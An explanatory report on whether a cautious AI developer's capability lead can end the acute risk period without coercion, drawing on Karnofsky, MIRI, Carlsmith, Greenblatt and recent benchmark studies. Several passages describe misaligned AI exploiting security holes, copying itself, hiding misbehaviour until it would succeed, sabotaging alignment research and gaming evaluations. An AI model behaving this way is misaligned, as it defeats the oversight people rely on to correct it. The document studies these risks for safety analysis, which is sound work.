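# Can a Protective Lead in AI End the Acute Risk Period Without Coercion?

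## What a protective lead is meant to achieve

A protective lead is an advantage in AI capability that a relatively cautious company or government holds to reduce the risk from other people's AI systems. The idea comes from the debate about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build systems far more capable than today's, and people who worry about the results expect some developers to be much less careful than others. If a careful developer builds such a system first, nobody else will be able to match it for some time. Supporters of the strategy hope the leader can use that time to make the world safe from the careless developers' systems. Critics answer that the lead is temporary, and that a leader who wants the safety to last will eventually have to stop its rivals by force.

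Most of this danger comes from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky 2022) describes how ordinary training could produce it. (Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and later joined the AI company Anthropic.) Developers reward a system for behaviour that looks good to a human judge, so they sometimes reward a successful trick. They also penalise the bad behaviour they catch. If they trust the system as soon as they stop catching any, they may have taught it only to wait until misbehaving would succeed. Karnofsky treats this as a working assumption. But if it is even roughly right, no developer, including a cautious leader, can establish that a system is safe just by watching it behave.

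People can also do the damage on purpose, with a system that works as designed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists cyberattacks and biological weapons alongside loss of control, and argues that the size of all these risks depends on how developers build and test their models. He also points out that a sizable number of actors can now build powerful AI. One careful company can therefore address only its own share of the risk.

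### The acute risk period

The acute risk period is the time when some actor could build or release an AI system that causes an irreversible catastrophe, and nothing reliably stops them.

The concept is a little older than the phrase. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, considered a future in which every AI project carries some chance of a fast takeoff (a sudden jump in an AI system's capability) that destroys humanity or its prospects. In such a future, the chance of survival falls exponentially until somebody ends the period of risk. If each project independently carries a chance p of catastrophe, the chance of surviving n projects is (1 − p)^n. If p were 2%, for example, humanity would have a 36% chance of surviving 50 projects and less than a 2% chance of surviving 200. Halving p would help, roughly doubling the number of projects it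 takes to reach the same chance of survival, but that chance would still fall toward zero as projects continued. To prevent this, either dangerous projects have to stop or p has to come down close to zero for everybody.

Dewey found four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the acute risk period: international coordination, a "sovereign" AI that acts on its own authority, a human project that draws its power from AI, and some other decisive technological advantage. Only international coordination could begin without someone gaining a large lead.

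The phrase itself seems to come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) refers readers to Dewey's paper but doesn't use the phrase. It appears in a fundraising appeal that December, in which MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from the outcome it wanted. MIRI argued that for the long-run future to go well, people need a stable period in which to work out what they want from it. They can't have one while AI may destroy them within decades, because decisions made under that time pressure are likely to go catastrophically wrong. So the acute risk period must end first, and ending it takes some risk-mitigating technology. MIRI thought the most likely source of the technology was artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across most fields) that does a small set of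 science and engineering tasks and has no more capability than those tasks require. Building such an AGI safely would take a trustworthy, security-minded project with a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety.

The lead comes in near the end of this chain, and it only gives the project time to get its own system right. The project then ends the danger by using that system for a "pivotal act", the field's term for a single action, usually taken with AI's help, large enough to remove the danger from everyone else's AI. MIRI added that it knew of no existing project that met all its conditions, and that it saw other, less likely paths to a good outcome.

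The phrase has since been used more broadly, and MIRI has changed its strategy. LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period*, a short community wiki entry, applies the phrase to any time when it is possible to destroy all of civilization, including by nuclear war, and ends the period when humanity has spread across the stars. No lead in AI could achieve that on its own, and the narrower definition above is the one that matters for this dispute. MIRI, which probably coined the phrase, no longer looks to a well-run project with a technological edge. In its 2024 strategy update, it judged that governments had become more likely to regulate, and that humanity might take on a "megaproject" aimed at ending the acute risk period. By the end of 2025, it was campaigning against the race to superintelligence that any lead depends on, saying that the world needs to stop the race and that this will require international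 coordination (MIRI 2025).

### The deployment problem

Karnofsky's essay clearly illustrates the choice a leader faces, using an imaginary AI company called Magma. Magma has good reason to think that it can develop transformative AI (here, AI that can do most of the work people do to advance science and technology) within a year. It also has more than six months, but less than two years, before there is much chance of anyone else deploying such AI. Karnofsky asks what Magma should do.

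If Magma deploys, it runs *action risk*, the chance that its own system turns out to have goals nobody intended and causes the catastrophe. Karnofsky thinks free access to the internet could be enough for a capable system to exploit security holes, copy itself and recruit human helpers. If Magma holds back, it runs *inaction risk*, the chance that another developer, quite possibly a less careful one, deploys while Magma waits. This dilemma is usually called the deployment problem. In principle, Magma should deploy once waiting becomes more dangerous than deploying, but it can only guess at both risks, and it has commercial and psychological reasons to believe that its own systems are the safe ones.

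A third possibility is what makes a lead look protective. Suppose that Magma gets systems that are both powerful and reasonably safe. Karnofsky lists what it could do with them about everyone else's:

- find and patch the security holes that a misaligned system would exploit, and give companies and governments tools to spot dangerous activity;
- speed up alignment research and share the results with competitors;
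- help governments and companies watch one another for risky behaviour without exposing trade secrets, and produce evidence that the risk is real;
- help a government or an international body enforce rules, by means that run up to military applications.

He says defence works only if the safe systems, together with the people and money behind them, are at least as powerful as the unsafe ones, and he calls this a moving target. Defence reduces inaction risk "for the time being", and the leader may have to repeat it many times. He thinks other uses could reduce the risk more decisively, but says enforcement raises many concerns of its own.

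In November 2026, Amodei estimated that the American developers are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). These are one chief executive's estimates of the gaps between today's models, which may not carry over to the final stretch that Karnofsky had in mind. Still, a real company in Magma's position would probably have less time against its American rivals than the shortest window in his scenario. Its lead over Chinese developers would fall in the lower half of his range.

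The picture also depends on why the followers are racing. If they would gladly slow down as long as the others did, the leader could offer them a way out. But in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Karnofsky rejected the view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone wishes to slow down and feels forced to race. If he is right, some followers are racing because they want to, and fewer followers will accept the leader's offers.

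### A lead over whom?

The companies and officials who argue for a lead today are often thinking of authoritarian states rather than a careless competitor like Magma's. In a paper that imagines two versions of the US–China contest in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape its rules and norms. In his January 2026 essay, as summarised in Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, Amodei asks democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By November he was calling for the industry to slow down, but according to WPXI he still thought a full stop was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

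A developer can have a lead over an authoritarian state without having one over careless developers, and vice versa. An American company might be a year ahead of every Chinese developer but two weeks ahead of a reckless competitor in California. Recklessness is what matters for the acute risk period, because a misaligned system does damage regardless of its developer's nationality. A lead over an authoritarian state matters for this period only to the extent that the state would have been less careful than the leader, or would have used an obedient AI system to do something irreversible.

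Not every plan for influencing other developers needs a lead, either. Anthropic describes its own strategy as a "race to the top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting the competition for staff and customers spread them, rather than building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He adds that a company can do this from second place, which Amodei concedes, and that he finds Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate.

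### What counts as ending the period

A quiet year while the cautious actor is ahead is weak evidence that the danger is over, because the followers can't yet build dangerous AI. The acute risk period has ended only if the risk stays low when the first follower reaches the capability the leader had at the start, and remains low as others do, including followers nobody has heard of yet.

The risk doesn't have to reach zero for the acute risk period to end. It is enough for the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens given that none has happened yet, to fall and keep falling. A 2% risk this year that halves every year adds up to less than 4% over all of time, whereas a risk that stays at 2% a year makes a catastrophe more likely than not after about 35 years. If the rate is low only because of the leader's own efforts, and rises again when the lead is gone, the acute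 risk period has not ended.

The definition of the acute risk period suggests three ways the risk could stay low. Followers might be unable to build the dangerous system, because they lack the chips or because somebody would stop them. They might be able to build it but choose not to, because a safe design has become just as cheap and everybody knows how to make one. Or somebody might release a dangerous system, but it might be able to do little damage. A lasting solution might combine all three, which require very different amounts of coercion.

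### Degrees of coercion

A leader, or the government behind it, could bring any of this about by means ranging from gifts to bombing. The table lists them roughly in that order, along with the options each leaves a follower who doesn't want to cooperate.

| Means | What the leader or its government does | What an unwilling follower can do |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety methods | Gives away techniques for making AI systems safer | Ignore them |
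| Defensive technology | Helps everyone patch software and detect attacks | Carry on building |
| Voluntary norms | Adopts safeguards in public and presses others to match them | Decline, at some cost to its reputation |
| Bargains | Offers money, access or information in return for restraint | Turn the offer down |
| Domestic law | Requires tests or licences, or forbids some systems, on its own territory | Lobby, sue or leave the country |
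| Export controls and sanctions | Cuts off chips, tools or finance | Smuggle, find other suppliers or make its own |
| Sabotage | Damages the follower's project, for instance by cyberattack | Hide, defend itself or retaliate |
| Military force | Destroys the project or threatens to | Fight or give in |

The domestic law row is hard to classify because a licensing rule applies to companies that never agreed to it, and the state will fine or close those that disobey. The rule has to be binding, since a voluntary one would give no protection from the most reckless developer, who could decline it. Whether a lead can end the acute risk period without coercion therefore depends partly on how coercion is defined. If it includes every rule that binds the unwilling, only the first four rows count as non-coercive. If it includes only violence, a leader could cripple a rival's economy and still claim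 to have coerced nobody.

The rest of this report distinguishes lawful domestic regulation and treaties that states enter freely from force or sabotage against rivals. A company under a domestic law can usually go to court and campaign to change it, and a state can refuse a treaty, but the target of a cyberattack has no such recourse. *Coercive use* of a lead means using it to stop or restrict followers against their will, from sanctions at the mild end to sabotage and military force. A state that signs a treaty under threat of any of these has not entered it freely.

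Export controls are a borderline case that belongs with sanctions as a mild form of coercion. A government that forbids its own firms to sell chips is regulating at home, but it does so to hold back people abroad who have no say in the matter. The American lead already depends partly on these controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has also stopped serving companies that are majority-owned from restricted regions such as China, though a private firm's choice of customers is harder to call coercion than a state's embargo. Anyone who wants a lead without any coercion would therefore have to object to part of how the present one is maintained, regardless of how the leader uses it.

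A lead can bring about lasting safety in five main ways. The leader can use the extra time for safety research and share the results. It can build defensive technology that makes rivals' systems less dangerous, set norms that rivals copy, or use its position to secure laws and agreements. Or it can use its advantage to stop rivals outright.

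## The argument that a lead only delays the danger

All five routes have the leader doing something with its lead. The basic argument against protective leads starts with a leader that does nothing except stay ahead and behave responsibly:

1. Followers catch up. Whatever the leader can build now, others will be able to build after some limited time.
2. Some of those followers will be careless, or will want to do harm.
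3. One careless follower is enough, because the catastrophe is irreversible.
4. Therefore, a lead that the leader doesn't use changes the date of the catastrophe and not the outcome.

A defender of protective leads can accept all of this, since nobody proposes to leave the lead unused. But the defender must explain which premise the leader will make false and why it will stay false after the lead ends.

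The second premise doesn't require much pessimism about developers. If each of twenty followers has a 95% chance of being careful enough, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them isn't. The third premise is too strong, because a careless developer's system might fail, or do limited damage and frighten everyone else into taking precautions. The argument needs only that each careless system has some chance of causing the catastrophe and that careless systems keep appearing.

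### What the winner does next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen addresses people who want the United States to race China to AGI. He finds it highly plausible that the US would get there first, by a year or at most two, because only one side is racing, but he asks what the US would do with that lead.

In his account, winning speeds up the followers. Once the US has demonstrated its AGI, other governments know that AGI can be built, have a system to imitate or steal, and have a new reason to hurry. He imagines Xi Jinping declaring a national emergency and China racing to its own AGI within a year.

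Gwern gives examples of what the US might do in the meantime. It could hack Chinese AI programmes on a massive scale, or lobby the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share or license the technology to buy China off, or do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10% before the Chinese systems arrive. He challenges supporters of racing to name their own plan and explain why governments would carry it out instead of settling for an easier stopgap. He also asks who "you" are in such a plan, since the person who favours an exit strategy today may have no say over it when the time comes.

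A popular answer is that the AGIs will think of something, but Gwern calls this unserious. Better advice won't help if the leader is unwilling to carry out any plan that would work.

Gwern's historical parallel is the Manhattan Project. He thinks its leaders should have asked the same question once it was obvious that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb projects. By building the bomb, the US made sure that the Soviet Union would want one too. The mathematician John von Neumann's answer was to attack Moscow at once. Gwern thinks this could, at least in theory, have preserved the American monopoly, but that it was never going to happen.

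The nuclear parallel supports the first premise well, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, only four years after the Americans. The parallel supports the third premise much less, because several more states have acquired nuclear weapons since then and none has destroyed civilisation with them. A nuclear weapon normally does nothing until someone decides to use it, and a government tempted to do so can expect retaliation. A developer that loses control of an AI system hasn't decided to attack anyone, so the threat of retaliation could at best have made it more careful beforehand.

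Gwern's list also leaves out the first things Karnofsky's Magma would do, which are to fix security holes and share safety research. That is a real gap, but anyone who relies on those measures must also explain why the followers' systems would be harmless a year later.

### The exchange under *The Checklist*

People much closer to the AI companies have had a version of this argument. In September 2024, Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist*, a personal view of what a developer in Anthropic's position needs to do. He divides the work into three chapters. In the first, the developer prepares, and perhaps its top priority is staying close to the frontier. In the second, roughly human-level AI does much of the safety research. In the third, AI is broadly superhuman, and Bowman hopes to have no checklist items left. By then, he expects governments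 to be heavily involved and the company to have made its most important decisions.

Bowman accepts something close to the second premise. He thinks it very unlikely that the entire AI ecosystem will keep the risks under control indefinitely, so he wants developers to help governments strengthen society's defences.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, commented that Bowman's plan lacked a clear exit. He wanted Bowman to describe the state the world ends up in and argue that it is acceptable. As far as he could tell, Bowman proposed to solve alignment more or less perfectly and then hand over to the government. Greenblatt thought few plausible research bets could deliver a perfect solution. He also worried that after the handover the government would by default build wildly superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

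Greenblatt's own exit plan stops earlier, at AI systems about as capable as the best human experts and trustworthy enough that people could defer to them even on questions that people can't check. Those systems would then have more than three years to work out what to do next, before anyone needed to build something much smarter to stay competitive. When another commenter asked how he would make the systems that trustworthy, he replied that he had some specific proposals but no amazing ones, and that the main plan was to have AI do huge amounts of research.

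Three years is a long time to wait if followers don't wait too. A commenter, RobertM, gave the reasoning that would push a careful developer onward, though he said he didn't endorse it. In this reasoning, if the careful developer has human-level AI, others probably have it too or soon will, and most of them will be less careful. Human-level AI isn't enough to stop them from doing something stupid, so the careful developer has to be first to superhuman AI as well. RobertM asked how Greenblatt's alternative could lead to a stable equilibrium that the second developer to reach human-level AI wouldn't immediately upset.

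Greenblatt answered that the US government and its allies should prevent anyone from building AI that is qualitatively smarter than humans. He thought that human-level AI would make this much easier. It could improve satellite tracking of data centres and methods for verifying an agreement, and demonstrations of the danger would make governments more willing to pay for enforcement. RobertM doubted that the US government would be able and willing to enforce a worldwide moratorium. He thought that a solution would need some qualitatively new technology, possibly a social one, but he didn't say what.

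The only detailed answer to the problem of the second actor was a ban. A comment thread between a few people can't show that no other equilibrium exists. But Greenblatt had clearly thought about the problem, and he didn't suggest that followers would hold back unless somebody made them or gave them a reason to. His ban would be ordinary regulation inside the United States, and it could be a freely chosen treaty among allies. Imposing it on China if China refused to join would be a coercive use of the lead.

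### How much a delay is worth

The numbered argument leaves out how likely a catastrophe is in any given year. A hazard-rate model adds this. If h(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the chance of surviving for T years is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The integral adds up the hazard over the whole period. This is Dewey's (1 − p)^n with time in place of the number of projects. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody knows the real hazard.

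Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.1 a year. Over ten years the integral comes to 1, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. Now suppose a cautious leader stays a year ahead, and generously assume that its own systems carry no risk. The first year is then safe, the integral falls to 0.9, and the risk over the same ten years is about 59%. The delay has some value because it raises the expected time until the catastrophe from ten years to eleven, but the risk still approaches 100% over time.

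If the hazard starts at 0.1 per year and halves every year, its integral over all future time converges to 0.1/ln 2, or about 0.144, so the total risk is about 13%. The value of a one-year delay depends on whether the halving starts during the lead or only when the followers arrive.

| How the hazard behaves | Risk without a lead | Risk with a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1 a year (risk over ten years) | 63% | 59% |
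| Halves every year, but only after followers arrive (risk for ever) | 13% | 13% |
| Halves every year from the start (risk for ever) | 13% | 7% |

In the last row, precautions improve while the leader is alone at the front, and the followers arrive after the hazard has fallen to 0.05. The lead cuts the total risk by almost half even though the leader stops nobody. This is the best case for mere delay, and it relies on somebody, not necessarily the leader, making progress on safety in the meantime. The lead matters much more if the leader can turn a constant hazard into a falling one, which would reduce the long-run chance of catastrophe from near certainty to 13%.

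The hazard h is also roughly n × c × d, where n is the number of actors able to build a dangerous system, c is the chance that one of them releases such a system in a given year, and d is the chance that a release ends in an irreversible catastrophe. The risk could therefore stay low because fewer actors can build the system, fewer of them release it, or a release is less likely to end in catastrophe. If n is 10 and c and d are each 10%, the hazard is 0.1. Halving all three lowers it to 0.0125, and the ten-year risk to about 12%, so a combination of modest measures can reduce the risk a lot. But a hazard that stayed at 0.0125 would still add up to a 71% risk over a century, and n tends to rise as AI gets cheaper to build, so the measures have to keep improving.

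This model may exaggerate the danger by treating the risks from each year and each developer as independent. Greenblatt guessed that a developer making only a token effort at safety would run a risk of around 25% with AI no smarter than people. Much of that risk came from uncertainty about whether the default training methods produce an egregiously misaligned system. If four careless developers each ran an independent 25% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 68%. But if they all used the same methods, and those methods either worked for everyone or failed for everyone, the chance would be 25% however many developers there were.

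This would weaken the delay argument considerably, because followers could arrive one after another without adding to the danger. It would also make the leader's tests more valuable, since the leader would be the first to learn whether the common methods work. But Greenblatt's estimate doesn't cover systems far smarter than people, and he thinks the risk of misalignment is much higher for those. A world that got through the first stage by luck would face the problem again.

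### How long leads last

Gwern gave the winner a year or two, and most publicly documented leads are shorter. The most useful comparison for the delay argument is between closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Once an open-weight model has a dangerous capability, that capability is no longer limited to a handful of companies, because anyone with enough computing power can run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

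The research organisation Epoch AI tracks this gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Its earlier estimate was three months. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, but Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher five months before.

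The gap seems to be somewhat longer in cybersecurity, where a capable model can do damage without any physical equipment. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow hacking tasks and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer exercises in simulated networks. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten that AISI had measured with earlier open-weight models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, though it was probably the best open-weight model at the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, published in October 2026, places GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a separate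 cyber index.

Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often reach open models through outside providers, who may serve a degraded version. If the factor of two is right and applies to Epoch AI's index, the average lag is closer to eight months than four.

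No closed developer has much of a lead. In Epoch AI's published scores and release dates, first place passed between OpenAI and Google four times from November 2025 to March 2026. Google held it for 23 days the first time and 14 days the second. Some of these changes are probably noise. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 3 Pro in December, it was ahead by 0.3 points, and the uncertainty range around each score was about ten points wide. It would be fairer to call the two companies level. If one of them is much more careful than the other, being ahead does almost nothing to protect its caution.

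A follower can also close the gap at once by stealing the leader's model. Greenblatt thought that once AI could make AI researchers more than five times as productive, its developer would need security that could withstand the best-resourced state attackers. Bowman had set a lower standard for early human-level AI, requiring security against all but the most sophisticated state attacks. Even perfect security for the model would not protect the ideas behind it. Bowman points out that a few sentences are often enough to express an important research finding, and that staff who leave will remember it.

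The true leads may be longer than these measurements, which run from one release to another and so miss the time a company spends using a model internally before releasing it. A follower with an equally good model may also have far fewer chips, and so run far fewer copies. But the plans above need a much longer gap. Greenblatt wanted more than three years with human-level AI, over three times the longest of these measured lags. Export controls might lengthen a lead, but a wait that long probably requires followers to agree to it or someone to stop them.

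In the illustrative model, a four-month lead that leaves a constant hazard of 0.1 unchanged cuts the ten-year risk from 63% to 62%.

### Whether a lead compounds

The main reply to these numbers is that the gaps between today's models may be a poor guide to the gaps once AI does most AI research. The leader's AI would help build a better AI, which would speed up the research further, while followers still relied mostly on people. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) mention two widely read essays, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, that explored how even a small initial lead could give a nation a decisive advantage in this way.

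To illustrate the effect of such a speed-up, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. The last of a planned class of American submarines would then be badly outdated before its first deployment. Each year's lead over a rival would be worth ten years of ordinary research.

But an advantage in capability can grow while the lead in time stays the same. Suppose the leader is four months ahead, and any developer's progress becomes ten times faster once it has automated its research. By the time the follower automates its own research, the leader is ahead by forty months of progress at the old pace, which is ten times the earlier gap. The follower then speeds up too. If it follows the same path as the leader, it reaches every later milestone four months behind, even if progress keeps accelerating.

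The lead in time grows only if something puts the follower on a slower path. The follower might have fewer chips or less money, or the leader might keep its methods secret or interfere directly. Otherwise compounding doesn't refute the first premise, because the careless follower still arrives just as soon. But compounding does let the leader get more done beforehand. If the leader does forty months' worth of work in four months, it might build defences that a follower's system can't overcome, or find a safe design that is just as cheap. It might also become strong enough to shut the follower down.

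Nobody can be confident that the speed-up will be this large. Greenblatt took Bowman's definition of human-level AI, a drop-in replacement for any remote worker, to imply that AI research would go more than ten times faster, and perhaps thirty. But he also thought that if such AI arrives soon, there is perhaps a 40% chance that algorithmic progress would slow so dramatically that better software would no longer be an important input. Chips would then matter more, and a leader couldn't widen its lead just by having its AI write better code.

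Even a large research advantage protects nobody until its results are put to use. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues in an interview that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it. The same is probably true of hospitals and power companies. A leader's AI might design forty months' worth of defences in four months, but the people installing them would not work ten times faster.

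The measured gaps don't show much compounding so far. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag grew from three months to four, and the gap in scores from around seven points to eight. AISI found the cyber gap narrowing, while Epoch AI's October estimate on its own cyber index was near the top of AISI's latest range. These changes are small, and the cyber figures come from different tests. A steady lag in months wouldn't rule out compounding, for the reason just given. A growing gap in scores would be a sign of it, but one point is too small an increase to count. This evidence also predates the stage that matters most to the argument, when AI does nearly all of the research.

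A cautious leader would gain less from compounding than a reckless one. The leader will be forty months' worth of progress ahead when the follower automates its research only if it puts all of its AI researchers to work on making AI more capable. If it puts half of them on safety and defence instead, it gets about twenty months' worth of progress in each area. If it puts all of them on safety and defence, as Greenblatt's plan to stop near human level might require, the follower's AI will be as capable as the leader's by then. The leader will have forty months' worth of safety work, and the outcome will depend on whether that is enough and whether the follower will use it.

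## Spending the lead on safety research

Spending a lead on safety research works only if the leader slows down without losing its place, uses the time and its own models to work out how to build a safe system, and passes the methods on to followers who then use them. Slowing down and doing the research make the leader's own system safer, but the leader doesn't control what the followers build.

### Burning a lead

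Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, distinguishes two ways a single developer can slow down without anyone else's agreement. A developer that is *burning a lead* slows down only for as long as it can without falling behind. A developer that is *dropping out of the race* slows down or stops even though others will overtake it, perhaps because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity.

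A developer that burns its lead on safety research gains no more time than the length of the lead. Carlsmith warns that this might not be much if every cautious developer races to build up a lead to burn. A developer that drops out of the race can take as long as it likes and publish what it finds, but those still racing go on creating the danger. A developer that pauses may not know whether it is burning a lead or dropping out. When Anthropic delayed training its latest model in November 2026, for example, it presumably didn't know how advanced its rivals' unreleased models were.

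Followers can catch up with a paused leader even without new chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a follower with half the leader's computing power would catch up in eight months, and one with a tenth would take a little over two years. The rate might fall if a pause reduced total research, or rise if AI took over the research.

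*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), analyses something close to burning a lead. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk until the more capable firm passes the threshold, after which a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. Under a pair of strategies called pacing, a firm that is behind always races, while the firm in front advances to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. Of pacing and racing, only pacing is an equilibrium when the hazard is high, only racing is when it is low, and both are in between. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide their progress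 from each other.

The firms in the model care only about profit, so a leader may not need to be altruistic to pause. But the model's safety threshold rises on its own, no faster when the leader pauses, and protects both firms equally. A real leader would have to speed up safety research and get the follower to use it.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, illustrates what dropping out achieves on its own. In his model, three equally advanced companies each put half of their computing power into capability research and together run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one of them cuts that research to almost nothing, the other two slow down somewhat, and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule made all three cut as much, the risk would fall to 6%. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan took the 75% from a published scenario. The model also assumes that the company that cuts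 back can't make its rivals safer, so anything it could teach them would be an additional benefit.

### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

A lead of a few months would be too short for most research programmes, so the case for using it for safety research depends on AI doing most of that research. Carlsmith takes this up in another essay, which describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, which is the compounding discussed earlier, AI speeds up AI research. In the safety loop, AI systems that people can already use safely help to make the next ones safe, measure how dangerous they are, and restrain development when necessary. The safety loop has to either outpace the capability loop or restrain it. If AI can do capability research while alignment research still depends on people, Carlsmith expects disaster unless developers show a great deal of restraint.

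The best time to burn a lead, on this view, is in what he calls the "sweet spot". This is a range of capability that meets two conditions:

- AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety work, if developers can get them to do it.
- They have no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken against it.

A developer that pauses before this point gets less help from AI, while one that pauses after it is working with systems that could take over if they chose to. Carlsmith's plan is therefore to reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible, and get the models to do a huge amount of useful safety work. The last step is "Hopefully things are a lot better after that." Better precautions can also widen the sweet spot, since a system that could escape from one company's computers might not be able to escape from another's better-secured ones.

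Carlsmith himself doubts much of this. There may be no sweet spot, because AI that can transform safety research may already be able to take over. Capabilities may be advancing so fast that developers pass through the sweet spot before they can get much done. Or the models may be able to do the work but fail to, either because people can't tell good alignment research from bad or because the models sabotage it. AI may also learn to automate capability research much earlier than safety research. Carlsmith accepts that people should be sceptical of anyone who plans to race to the brink and stop at the last moment.

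Carlsmith's framework compares how capable a developer's AI is with how capable it could safely be. John Wentworth, commenting on the essay, objected that these levels differ from one developer to another, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had discussed this complication in an earlier essay and left it out for simplicity. It matters a lot for a protective lead, because a follower that builds the same model without the leader's precautions may not be in the sweet spot.

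### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

There is now some evidence that AI can do part of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. The study covered ten failures, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception (stating something the model knows to be false) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

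For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model. Each read a literature survey and the others' results, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing how well it worked. Each then had about 30 minutes on a single chip to train the model. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. The program rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The automated researchers weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

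On all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the original model on another benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, but they were partial. In some comparison runs on sycophancy, the system closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing an idea for fixing one of the failures. For all seven of the ten failures these ideas covered, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the automated researchers from a human idea didn't improve their results. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The price is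 more impressive, at about $4 an hour for an automated researcher against $150 for a human one.

A leader would need its current model to make a stronger successor safe, and the study includes an early test of this. The slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, Sonnet had been optimising for this kind of audit. It is also only two points below Opus 4.8 on Epoch AI's index, so the study doesn't show whether the same approach would work across a large jump in capability.

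It also provides no evidence about failures that nobody has a benchmark for. Some dangerous behaviour may be too rare to measure in today's models, or may appear only when a much more capable model works on its own for days. Testing for such behaviour would take far longer than 30 minutes, so Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research will speed up less than capability research. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by automated researchers resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. But these systems weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about a more capable system that tried hard to hide its cheating.

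### When the research looks right

Automated research can also go wrong without sabotage. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that even well-meaning AIs doing the research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align and assess the next. At every step, somebody has to estimate the chance that the new system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Nobody can safely find out by giving it a real opportunity to do serious harm, so the estimate has to rest on indirect evidence, which people may be systematically bad at interpreting.

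Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose that a misaligned system has a 20% chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, it has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of passing them all. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems that do research to make this problem worse, since many of them will be copies of the same model. Training on human approval also removes only the errors that people notice. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the mistake, but here the experiment that exposes it might itself cause a catastrophe.

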